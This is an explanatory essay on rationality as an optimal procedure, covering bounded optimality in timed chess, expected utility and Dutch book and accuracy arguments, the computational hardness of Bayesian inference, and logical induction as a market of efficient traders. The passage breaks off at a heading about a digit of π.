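# Rationality as an optimal algorithm, and what the idea has meant for AI design

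## What it means to treat rationality as an optimal procedure

Rationality means believing and acting as one has good reason to. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have often tried to define it more exactly, as doing what an optimal procedure would do in the agent's place. Frank Ramsey in 1931, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, gave this idea a mathematical form in decision theory, and economists and designers of artificial intelligence built on their work. Accounts of this kind disagree about what the optimal procedure is, and even about what kind of thing it optimises.

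Timed chess illustrates the disagreement. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), by Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, uses a program that plays tournament games against grandmasters on an ordinary personal computer to separate two instructions that sound alike. A player who runs out of time loses, whatever the position. The first instruction is "play the best move". Chess is finite, so every position has a move that secures the best result the player can force. Minimax search finds that move by following every line of play to its end, assuming that each side always picks the continuation that is best for itself, and working backwards. Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of AI, pointed out in 1957 that this search would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe, as Gregory Wheeler relates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.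 A program that carries out the full search therefore runs out of time before it makes its first move, and loses.

The other instruction is "run the best program". If the computer has eight megabytes of program memory, or about 67 million bits, it can hold any of 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, which is a finite number. Most of them do not play legal chess. Each of the rest would earn some average score against the grandmasters with the clock running, and at least one must earn the highest, although Russell and Subramanian could not yet identify it. This best program will sometimes play an inferior move, because finding the better one would have used up minutes that it needs later in the game. The minimax program would choose only correct moves if it had enough time, but its results with the clock running are terrible.

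### What a claim of optimality has to specify

A claim that something is optimal needs a set of options and a score for comparing them. In the chess case, the options may be moves or programs, and the choice between those sets changes what counts as optimal. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, a utility function assigns a score to the whole history of events that the agent brings about. This function is part of the designer's problem, and the agent can do well by it without representing it internally.

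The range of environments matters as much. A chess program that sets crude traps might score best against beginners and worst against grandmasters, so which program is best depends on which opponents it will meet and how often. Russell and Subramanian give each possible environment a probability and use these probabilities to weight the program's average score.

The last rule concerns whether computing costs anything. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated why this matters in 1967, in a passage that Wheeler quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. To comply fully with the standard theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether a better theory could allow for the cost of thinking, but he suspected that any such allowance would lead to paradox, though he couldn't show this.

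The main proposals differ in what they compare, how they score it, which situations they consider, and whether they account for computation. Classical decision theory compares acts by how well they satisfy the agent's own preferences, averaged over the situations the agent thinks possible, and ignores the computation needed to choose. AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, follows the best of all possible rules of behaviour, scored by total reward across every environment that a computer program could simulate. It also ignores the computation required. Bounded optimality, the standard behind "run the best program", compares only programs that fit a given machine, and a program's slowness lowers its score. Simon's satisficing does not require an optimum, because the search stops at the first option that meets a preset standard.

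### Terms

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. A *prior* is an agent's credence before the evidence in question arrives. If someone draws a coin without looking from a box that holds one fair coin and one with heads on both sides, their prior that it is the two-headed coin is 1/2.

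*Conditionalisation* is the rule for updating the prior on evidence. The new credence in a hypothesis should equal the old credence in that hypothesis on the supposition that the evidence is true. Suppose the coin lands heads. The probability of heads was 1 if the coin has two heads and 1/2 if it is fair, so the new credence that it has two heads is (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2), which is 2/3. Bayes' theorem is the general form of this calculation.

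The *expected utility* of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Wheeler's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If the agent cares only about money, and each euro counts the same, the gamble is worth €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the value falls to zero.

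A *policy* fixes an action for every possible history of observations, as in "take an umbrella whenever the latest forecast gives rain more than a 40 per cent chance". Computer scientists also call this mapping an agent function. A *program* is the code that runs on a particular machine and produces the behaviour. If the same thermostat code is moved to a chip so slow that it reacts an hour late, the policy changes, and the room is cold for an hour in which it used to be warm. The same distinction explains the chess case, where minimax code specifies the right move for every position, but a real computer running it sits still until its time runs out.

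A function is *computable* if some program always finishes and returns the right value, as with multiplication. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, so some functions are not computable. The definition sets no time limit, so Russell and Subramanian add a stricter notion. A policy is *feasible* on a machine if some program makes that machine produce each of the policy's actions on time. Perfect chess is computable but not feasible under tournament time limits.

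A *universal Turing machine* is an idealised computer that can run any program, given the program's code as input. A laptop with unlimited memory would be one. Several theories of prediction favour hypotheses with short programs. The choice of universal machine matters in these theories because a task that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another.

### Standard, description and blueprint

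People can make three different claims about a fully specified ideal procedure: that it is the standard for judging agents, that it describes how good reasoners work internally, or that it is a blueprint for building them. Evidence for one claim may not bear on the others.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wheeler illustrates the point with arithmetic. The standard for correct sums is Peano's axioms, a short list of principles from which the truths about adding and multiplying whole numbers follow. The axioms also define what adding is, and a psychologist who studies addition presumes that the subjects are trying to do that and not, say, to write two numbers side by side. But nobody thinks the axioms describe what goes on in a person's head during a sum, and nobody would teach addition by handing them to a child. Wheeler treats advice separately, as prescriptive theory, which has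 to fit the abilities of whoever receives it. Children and adults may need different lessons even though the same axioms apply to both.

Much of the evidence about human reasoning bears on how well theories of rationality describe people. Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) reports experiments in which subjects had to predict the next symbol in a random sequence, where one symbol came up 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. Always predicting the common symbol would be right 70 per cent of the time, but almost no subject did this. They looked for a pattern and guessed the common symbol about as often as it appeared, which gives an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent. Expected utility theory fails to describe these people, but it works rather well as a standard, since it identifies the 12 percentage points of accuracy they lost.

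The descriptive claim has a weaker and a stronger form. Nick Chater's *Foundations of Rationality* (2025) distinguishes researchers who explain why behaviour succeeds by showing that it conforms to a rational standard from those who hold that the mind computes by that standard, at least approximately. Economists have long settled for the weaker form. Under Milton Friedman's "as if" method, a model may treat people as utility maximisers as long as they behave that way, whatever happens in their heads. Chater adds that rational models tend to succeed best in vision and the control of movement, which work fast and without deliberation. A close fit between behaviour and a rational standard is therefore poor evidence that people are consciously applying the standard.

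Findings of human error do not by themselves settle whether the standard of rationality is right. In *Inquiry under bounds*, a series of posts on the Brains blog, the philosopher David Thorstad describes two reactions to them. One is to blame the agent and conclude that people are irrational. The other is to blame the theory and look for something relevant that it left out. Thorstad suggests that the missing factor is cognitive architecture. What he calls the Standard Picture, on which rationality consists of consistent beliefs and coherent credences and preferences, applies the same requirements to "toddlers, teenagers, thirty-somethings and toads". He argues that the limits of a mind affect which mental actions are rational, just as the limits of a body affect which physical actions it is rational to attempt.

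People disagree about whether an ideal that nobody can reach is worth having. The writer David Chapman raised the doubt in an exchange on Twitter, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, responded in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018) with the example of a maze. Every solvable maze has a shortest path, but a walker at a junction cannot simply take the branch that lies on it. A walker with a poor memory does better to keep the left hand on the wall, which works in any maze whose walls connect the start to the exit. Such a walker should ignore even a truthful tip that the shortest path turns right, because anyone who leaves the wall once may end up circling an island of walls forever. The shortest path is useless to this walker as an instruction, but knowing that it exists shows that the left-hand rule can be improved on, which may lead somebody to write a mapping app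 that gets people out sooner.

The reply is convincing, but it establishes less than defenders of ideal rationality sometimes want. Yudkowsky himself notes that "shorter" is a fact about paths, whereas "better" depends on the walker. The existence of a shortest path does not show that distance from it is the right measure of how sensibly a forgetful walker has behaved. To judge that, one may want to compare the walker with others who are equally forgetful, which means changing the set of options.

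The claim that the ideal is a blueprint for building AI also needs its own support. According to Russell and Subramanian, AI researchers up to the 1990s usually tried to build towards the ideal directly, by designing programs that would eventually reach the right answer and then speeding them up with approximations and tricks. Russell and Subramanian believed, but said they could not prove, that such programs are poor starting points for performing well in limited time. Chater observes that large language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots, do not appear to rest on formal theories of reasoning, and that their abilities emerge as a by-product of training on vast amounts of text. He leaves open whether such theories will still be needed to explain how these models work.

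### Substantive and procedural rationality

A judgement of rationality can also concern either a result or the way someone reached it. Simon called behaviour *substantively* rational when it is appropriate to the agent's goals under the given conditions. His example is the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals and a suitable number of calories. Given the prices and contents of the foods, the problem has one correct answer, whatever the shopper's psychology. Behaviour is *procedurally* rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. For the diet, this concerns the method of finding the answer and how much calculation it needs compared with other methods.

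A sensible procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding the best choice. A shopper may find the cheapest adequate diet by luck. A salesman who wants the shortest route through twenty cities and back home has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours to choose from, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need nearly two years to list them. If he uses a good quick method and ends up with a slightly longer tour, he has reasoned well even though he missed the optimum. Simon held that there is no point in prescribing a best solution if no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of computing. Expert chess players work within that limit. They seldom consider as many as a hundred branches before they move, and they use a large memory of familiar patterns to choose which branches to examine.

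In *Inquiry Under Bounds*, Thorstad (2024) restates the contrast for philosophers. Substantive questions concern attitudes, such as what to believe or prefer, while procedural questions concern how to determine this through inquiry.

A theorist can take procedures themselves as the options and ask which is best, and the question about the eight-megabyte chess computer has this form. Procedural rationality can therefore involve optimising, even though Simon associated optimising with substantive rationality and wanted to replace the search for optimal solutions with a search for good ones.

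### Russell's four candidates

Russell and Subramanian list four properties that a theory of intelligent agents might aim at.

- A *perfectly rational* agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given its information, as though thinking took no time.
- A *calculatively rational* agent eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate, which in chess may be 10⁵⁰ times too late.
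- A *metalevel rational* agent finds, for each decision, the best combination of computations and action with the cost of the computing included, which the statistician I. J. Good called type II rationality.
- A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the program that does best, among all the programs its machine can run, in the environments that it faces.

Perfect rationality requires actions that no real program can produce in time. Metalevel rationality takes computation time into account, but choosing the best computations is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original decision. Russell and Subramanian therefore applied optimisation to programs, because designers control programs and a standard defined over the programs a machine can run never requires the impossible. But this standard varies with the hardware. The same chess moves may be optimal for an eight-megabyte computer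 and well short of optimal for a larger one.

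## Expected utility as the ideal, and the arguments for it

Perfect rationality requires an agent to maximise expected utility, which it can do only if its credences follow the rules of probability and its preferences can be represented on a numerical scale. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have argued for these conditions in three main ways, based on betting losses, accuracy, and axioms about preference.

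Credences are *coherent* if they obey three laws of probability. No credence is below 0. A logical truth, such as "it will rain or it won't", has credence 1. If A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in each. It follows that the credences in A and in not-A must add up to 1.

### The Dutch book argument

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. If its credences set the prices it considers fair for bets, it will pay €60 for a bet that returns €100 if A is true, and another €60 for a bet that returns €100 if A is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the agent spends €120, gets back €100, and loses €20 whether or not A is true. If its credences were 0.4 and 0.4 instead, a bookmaker could buy the same two bets from it for €80 and collect €100.

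A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. Frank Ramsey mentioned the possibility in passing, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct a Dutch book against betting prices that violate any of the laws of probability. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that if the prices obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The argument needs the converse because an agent would have little reason to start obeying the laws if agents who obeyed them faced the same sure losses.

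One objection is that the agent can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. Some writers on AI expect competition to weed out exploitable systems, but that is an empirical prediction that doesn't follow from the theorem. Another objection is that incoherence can also bring a sure gain. An agent that would buy each bet at €60 would also sell each at €60, and by selling both it would take in €120, pay out €100 and keep €20. The philosopher Alan Hájek gives the name "Czech book argument" to the parallel argument that agents should be incoherent because it makes sure gains possible. He answers it by letting agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent agent with credences 0.5 and 0.5 will then buy both bets if someone offers them at €40 each, and gain €20 for certain. Coherent agents can therefore make sure gains too, but only incoherent agents accept sure losses.

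Ramsey and de Finetti took the underlying fault to be a kind of inconsistency. This seems to me the better reading of the argument, because it applies even when nobody is betting. The two bets always pay €100 in total, so an agent that prices them at €60 each values a guaranteed €100 at €120. This reading still assumes that if bets are fair individually, they are also fair together, and someone who denies that can reject the conclusion.

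A similar argument supports conditionalisation. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, give a worked case. An agent has credence 0.8 in B and 0.4 in "A and B", so on learning B it should move to a credence of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, in A. It plans to move to 0.4 instead. Before anyone knows whether B is true, a bookmaker sells it two bets:

- one that pays $1 if A and B are both true, for 40 cents;
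- one that pays 40 cents if B is false, for 8 cents.

If B is false, the agent gets 40 cents back and has lost 8. If B is true, the bookmaker buys a bet on A from the agent for 40 cents, which the agent now thinks is a fair price. That bet cancels the first one, and the agent has again lost 8 cents, whether or not A is true. The bookmaker has to know the plan in advance, so the argument counts against a bad updating plan but not against an agent that plans to conditionalise and then fails to.

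### The accuracy argument

Many philosophers dislike resting a claim about belief on money. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce offered an alternative that measures how far credences lie from the truth. The most familiar measure, the Brier score, counts a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, then adds up the squared gaps between those values and the credences, so a lower score is better. Credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A have gaps of 0.4 and 0.6, so they score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether A is true or false. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. The second pair *dominates* the first because it is more accurate in both cases.

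In general, any incoherent credences are dominated by some coherent ones, meaning that the coherent ones have a better Brier score in every possible case, and coherent credences are never dominated. De Finetti had already proved that credences avoid sure loss exactly when they avoid being dominated under the Brier score, as Jason Konek notes in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*. De Finetti thought of the score as a practical penalty, whereas Joyce treated it as a measure of how good the credences are as beliefs.

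The argument assumes that accuracy is what makes credences good, that a rational agent does not hold credences it could know to be dominated, and that the score is of the right kind. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. If one adds up the gaps without squaring them, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 score 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and credences of 0.5 and 0.5 also score 1, so the second pair no longer dominates the first.

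Defenders answer that the plain gap between credence and truth is a bad measure of inaccuracy because it rewards exaggeration. Someone with credence 0.7 in rain expects a gap of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if they keep that credence, but only 0.3 if they raise it to 1, so they expect to do better by being certain. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap, the expected penalties are 0.21 and 0.30, so they expect to do best by staying at 0.7. A score is *strictly proper* if anyone whose credences are probabilities expects a lower penalty from them than from any alternative. The general theorem holds for a wide class of such scores. Not rewarding exaggeration is a good reason to prefer them, although a critic may reply that requiring strict propriety builds in a preference for probabilities from the start.

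The same kind of reasoning applies to plain belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* considers someone who believes two propositions that cannot both be true. If a false belief lowers the person's score by more than a true one raises it, the two beliefs give a negative total even if one of them is true, so suspending judgement on both is always better.

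### Axioms about preference

Neither argument so far mentions utility. Representation theorems supply it. They start from an agent's preferences and derive the numbers.

In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem of 1944, the agent ranks *prospects*, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states three axioms, which in words come to this:

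- *Ordering.* For any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, and if P is at least as good as Q and Q at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- *Continuity.* If P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- *Independence.* Mixing P and Q with the same chance of some third prospect R does not change which of them the agent prefers.

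If the preferences satisfy all three, there is a utility function *u* on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers P to Q exactly when the expected value of *u* is at least as high for P as for Q. For example, suppose someone prefers a trip to the sea to a museum visit, and a museum visit to staying at home. We can assign the sea a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If the person is indifferent between the museum and a 70 per cent chance of the sea with a 30 per cent chance of home, the museum's utility is 0.7. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale, but once they are chosen, the person's preferences determine all the other utilities.

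This theorem takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives them too. Savage's agent ranks *acts*, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. His axioms are as follows:

1. The ranking is complete and transitive.
2. If two acts have the same outcomes in some states, those shared outcomes make no difference to which act is better. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
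3. The agent ranks outcomes in the same way whichever event they depend on, leaving aside events that it treats as impossible.
4. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
5. The agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.
6. One can divide the states so finely that changing an act's outcome on any single piece never reverses a strict preference.
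7. If an act is better than every outcome that a second act might yield, it is at least as good as the second act. This extends the theorem to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

Given these conditions, there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function fixed except for its zero and unit, such that the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility. This uniqueness depends on treating an outcome as equally valuable in every state. Otherwise, other pairs of probability and utility functions would fit the same choices.

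Some of these axioms look more like principles of rationality than others. Completeness requires an agent to be able to compare any two options, even two very different careers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality, and the economist Robert Aumann began work on theories without it in 1962. Without continuity, an agent may value one thing infinitely more than another. Transitivity is harder to give up, partly because many apparent violations compare preferences at different times. For example, an animal may change its ranking of foods when a new option indicates what will soon be available, but this does not violate an axiom about preferences at a single moment.

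Independence has been the most disputed axiom. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais asked people to make two choices, given here in euros. The first was between €1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of €5 million, an 89 per cent chance of €1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second was between an 11 per cent chance of €1 million and a 10 per cent chance of €5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of €5 million in the second.

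No utility function fits both choices. If we set the utility of winning nothing to 0, the first choice implies that *u*(1m) is greater than 0.10 *u*(5m) + 0.89 *u*(1m), which means that 0.11 *u*(1m) is greater than 0.10 *u*(5m). The second choice implies the reverse. People who choose this way may be making a mistake, or it may be reasonable to care about certainty in a way that independence rules out. The theorem can't settle this, because it assumes independence.

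### What the conclusions leave open

All three arguments constrain how beliefs or preferences fit together, but they constrain the content of those beliefs or preferences much less. Konek observes that conspiracy theorists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction) may both be coherent, and so equally immune to Dutch books, although the superforecasters' credences are far better guides to action. For example, someone who is certain that the moon landings were faked can still obey the laws of probability by adjusting their other credences to fit that belief.

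The representation theorems also don't describe how the agent makes its choices. A program could store a list of ten prospects in order of preference and, when offered two of them, return whichever is higher on the list. If the list satisfies the axioms, an observer can describe the program as maximising expected utility, even though it stores no probabilities and does no multiplication. This is Friedman's "as if" reading again, and it follows here because the proof derives the utilities from the preferences. Nothing in Savage's theorem shows that his agent prefers an act *because* a calculation gave it a higher number.

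De Bona and Staffel hold that their own work, like Bayesian theory generally, identifies the right conclusion or decision but leaves open how a thinker reaches it.

### Could a machine follow the norm directly?

Using the norm as a procedure would mean storing the probabilities, updating them on the evidence, working out the expected utilities and choosing. The most literal version, which stores a probability for every possible combination of answers in a table, is impractical even for 100 yes-or-no propositions. The table would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that read a billion entries every second would need some 40 trillion years to read the table once.

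Designers of AI systems therefore look for structure. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which arrows point to each proposition from the ones it directly depends on, with a small table of probabilities for each proposition. If no proposition depends directly on more than three others, 100 propositions need at most 800 numbers. This solves the storage problem, but the agent still has to calculate with the network, for instance to find the probability of a disease given a set of symptoms.

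Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation of this kind is *NP-hard*. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Cooper's proof starts with the puzzle of finding values for some true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions. It turns the puzzle into a network that gives each variable an even chance of being true, has a node for each condition, and ends with a node that is true only if all the conditions hold. The last node has a probability above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for calculating such probabilities would also solve such puzzles quickly.

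Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximation is also NP-hard in general. This is true of estimating a probability, given some evidence, to within any fixed error smaller than 0.5. An algorithm that always answers 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so in the worst case one cannot quickly guarantee much better than a blind guess.

Checking for incoherence can be just as hard. A commenter on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sketched a proof using *n* bets. Each bet costs 1 and pays *n* + 1 if its own combination of three simple facts holds. The buyer pays *n* in total, so a single win makes a profit. The seller is therefore sure to lose exactly when at least one of the combinations holds in every possible case, and deciding whether that is true is NP-hard.

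These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast and reliable on every network, assuming NP-hard problems are as hard as commonly believed, but many networks are much easier. When at most one path connects any two propositions, exact calculation takes time roughly proportional to the size of the network. When there is no evidence to take into account, simulating the network 10,000 times is usually enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01. Simulation works less well when the evidence is improbable, because hardly any of the runs match it.

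The distinction also matters for claims about humans. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak about someone who wants to check 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency. Going through every combination of true and false would mean checking about 1.4 × 10⁴² cases, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. This rules out checking every case, but not checking consistency by other means. Programs that look for contradictions without trying every combination often handle industrial problems with thousands of variables. So the hardness results count heavily against perfect Bayesian reasoning as a blueprint for every environment, but a machine could still achieve it, or nearly achieve it, in an environment whose structure makes the computation easier.

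### Is an unreachable ideal still useful?

Critics often appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can". If nobody can make all their credences coherent, they argue, then nobody is required to. Coherence is hardest to achieve in logic and mathematics, because the laws of probability require certainty about every logical truth, however hard it is to prove.

One defence keeps the ideal as a standard for comparison but drops the claim that people are obliged to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares young children, who check few of their beliefs for consistency, with reflective adults, who check more. Neither group can check all of its beliefs, but it seems fair to call the adults more rational. On this view, we can use the ideal to rank the options that people can reach.

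The encyclopedia gives two reasons for doubt. First, an ideal agent with immediate access to every consequence of its beliefs would never need to infer anything, so it is unclear whether it would be a reasoner at all. Second, the comparison with idealised models in physics is shaky, because physicists later put friction back into their models, whereas philosophers often treat their conclusions about ideal agents as final. I think the first worry is less serious than it looks. Ranking credences by how close they are to coherence requires a set of coherent credences and a measure of distance, and we can specify both without imagining what an ideal agent would be like.

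But one still has to explain why being closer to coherence is better. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel tries to explain this by identifying a benefit of coherence, then finding a measure of distance on which moving closer to coherence brings more of that benefit. One such measure is the smallest total change that would make the credences coherent. The credences of 0.6 and 0.6 are 0.2 away, since one could lower each by 0.1 or either one by 0.2. De Bona and Staffel report that this distance always equals the largest sure loss a bookmaker can inflict with stakes of at most 1 per bet. With stakes of €100, that loss is €20, as in the first example. In this case a partial improvement is worthwhile, because moving to 0.55 and 0.55 halves this loss and lowers the agent's Brier score from 0.52 to 0.505 whatever happens.

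Some moves towards coherence can make an agent less accurate. An agent that changes its credences in A and not-A from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.7 becomes coherent, but if A is true its Brier score worsens from 0.52 to 0.98. In an earlier paper, *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, De Bona and Staffel accept that becoming less incoherent is not the same as becoming more accurate. They claim that certain ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy, such as moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences, with a suitable measure.

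Konek shows that even this route can be a mistake for someone who has evidence. Joshua knows that a coin has a 20 per cent chance of landing heads, but his credence is 0.2 in heads and also 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Moving to them is sure to improve his Brier score from 0.68 to 0.50, and it protects him from a Dutch book. But suppose he has to choose between option F, which is worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and option G, which is worth −1 for heads and 6 for tails. If he relies on his credence of 0.2 in heads, he picks G, whose expected value given the true chances is 4.6. After the move he picks F, whose expected value is 3.8. If he had relied on his credence in tails instead, he would have picked F both before and after the move, so the move wouldn't have helped.

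Joshua should keep 0.2 for heads and raise tails to 0.8. Given the known chances, his expected Brier score is then 0.32, compared with 0.50 for the "safe" correction, although he isn't guaranteed to become more accurate and will score badly if the coin lands heads. Konek concludes that openness to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well credences guide action, and proposes replacing it with scores based on the choices those credences lead to. If those scores are similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some route towards coherence is still guaranteed to improve both accuracy and the choice-based score. Staffel does not recommend moving to the nearest coherent credences as a general rule, and allows that evidence may favour another route.

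The defenders' reply therefore holds for some comparisons but not in general. An unreachable ideal can rank reachable options, but not by their distance from coherence alone, because that distance doesn't reflect what the agent knows about the world.

Boris Babic argues that comparisons between incoherent agents depend too much on luck. Another of De Bona and Staffel's examples shows how the evidence an agent happens to learn can matter. The agent has credence 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "not-A and B", and 0.9 in B. The first two should add up to the third, so the agent is 0.1 away from coherence. If it learns B and divides by 0.9, its credences in A and not-A both become about 0.44, and the distance grows to 0.11. If it learns that B is false and updates by the same rule, both conjunctions drop to 0 and the incoherence vanishes.

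De Bona and Staffel propose judging the agent's plan before the evidence arrives, by how much it would add to the sure loss the agent already faces. They compare two people who both start with these credences. If she learns B, Jane plans to move to 0.5 in A and 0.5 in not-A, while Clara plans to move to 0.3 and 0.7. Both would end up coherent, but only Jane's plan fits their earlier view that the two possibilities were equally likely.

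## Rational belief when logic itself takes time

Coherence requires certainty about every logical truth, so probability theory offers no guidance to someone who is still uncertain about one. In Savage's example, a person has to bet on a remote digit of π before calculating it, but the theory allows only a credence of 0 or 1.

### Logical omniscience

*Logical omniscience* is the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. It follows from the seemingly harmless rule that if A implies B, an agent's credence in B must be at least as high as its credence in A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, as it implies every logical truth, so a coherent agent must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

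Logical uncertainty differs from uncertainty about the world. Suppose someone knows which program a computer is running but not what it will output. If the input depends on a coin toss she didn't see, thinking won't tell her how the coin landed. She needs an observation, which she can then conditionalise on. If she knows the input but hasn't had time to work out the output, thinking alone should change her credence, although she has no new evidence to conditionalise on.

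The Dutch book test gives the wrong result here. As Ellery Eells noted in 1990, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit just by knowing one logical fact that the agent doesn't. An agent with credence 0.1 that the digit is a 7 will accept 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is. A bookmaker who has computed the digit and found a 7 is certain to gain 90 cents by buying the bet. The agent fails the test, yet 0.1 looks like the sensible credence for anyone who hasn't done the calculation.

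I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. He later used the term *dynamic probability* for a probability that changes through thinking alone, as when a chess player looks further ahead and becomes surer that a position is won. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking also weakened coherence and the Dutch book test. Under proposals like his, the rule about implication applies only once the agent has proved the implication. The agent may then keep its credence of 0.1 until it works out the digit, but it may equally keep a credence of 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the rule doesn't determine what the agent should believe before it has a proof.

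### A market in sentences

Their own proposal, *logical induction*, treats credences as prices. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a credence of 0.75.

Meanwhile, a theorem prover adds to a list of established sentences. On day *n*, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. The list grows slowly, and the reasoner has to set good prices for sentences the prover hasn't yet reached.

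A population of *traders* buys and sells at these prices. A trader is a program that computes, for each day, how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, based on the prices up to and including that day's. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price never makes them jump.

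A trader's holdings on a given day have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences that is still consistent with the list. A program can check this consistency because the check uses only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, across all days and all such assignments, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. The criterion of rationality is that no efficient trader exploits the market.

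Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem joins the list on day 10, the trader is never more than $5 down, and it gains 50 cents every day after that. A trader can also profit from sentences that will never be settled. Suppose the axioms prove neither A nor B but prove "A or B". Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5, and once "A or B" is on the list, they are worth at least $10 together.

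This weakens the Dutch book test in two ways. The bookmaker must be an efficient program, and it must be able to win an unlimited amount while risking only a bounded amount, so knowing one digit that the reasoner doesn't know is no longer enough.

### How an algorithm can meet the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can set such prices. The algorithm first lists all efficient traders by pairing every program with every possible time limit and cutting the program off when its time is up. For every whole-dollar budget *b*, it then makes a version of each trader that scales back its orders whenever they could lose more than *b* dollars in total.

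Next, it merges all these versions into one trader. The version of trader number *k* with budget *b* has a weight of 2 to the power of −(*k* + *b*), so the possible losses add up to at most $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too.

The last step is to set prices that the combined trader can't exploit. Suppose each sentence's price rose by the number of shares the trader would buy, or fell by the number it would sell, but always stayed between $0 and $1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm searches for an approximation close enough to limit the trader's gain on day *n* to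 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The trader's total gain is then less than $1, so neither the combined trader nor any trader inside it exploits the market.

Continuity matters most for sentences about the market itself. Take the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". It is true and worth buying if its price is below 50 cents, and false and worth selling otherwise. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. A continuous trader has to pass through a price at which it does neither. For a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the price converges to 50 cents, so closely that efficient traders can't tell whether it is below 50 cents.

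### A distant digit of π

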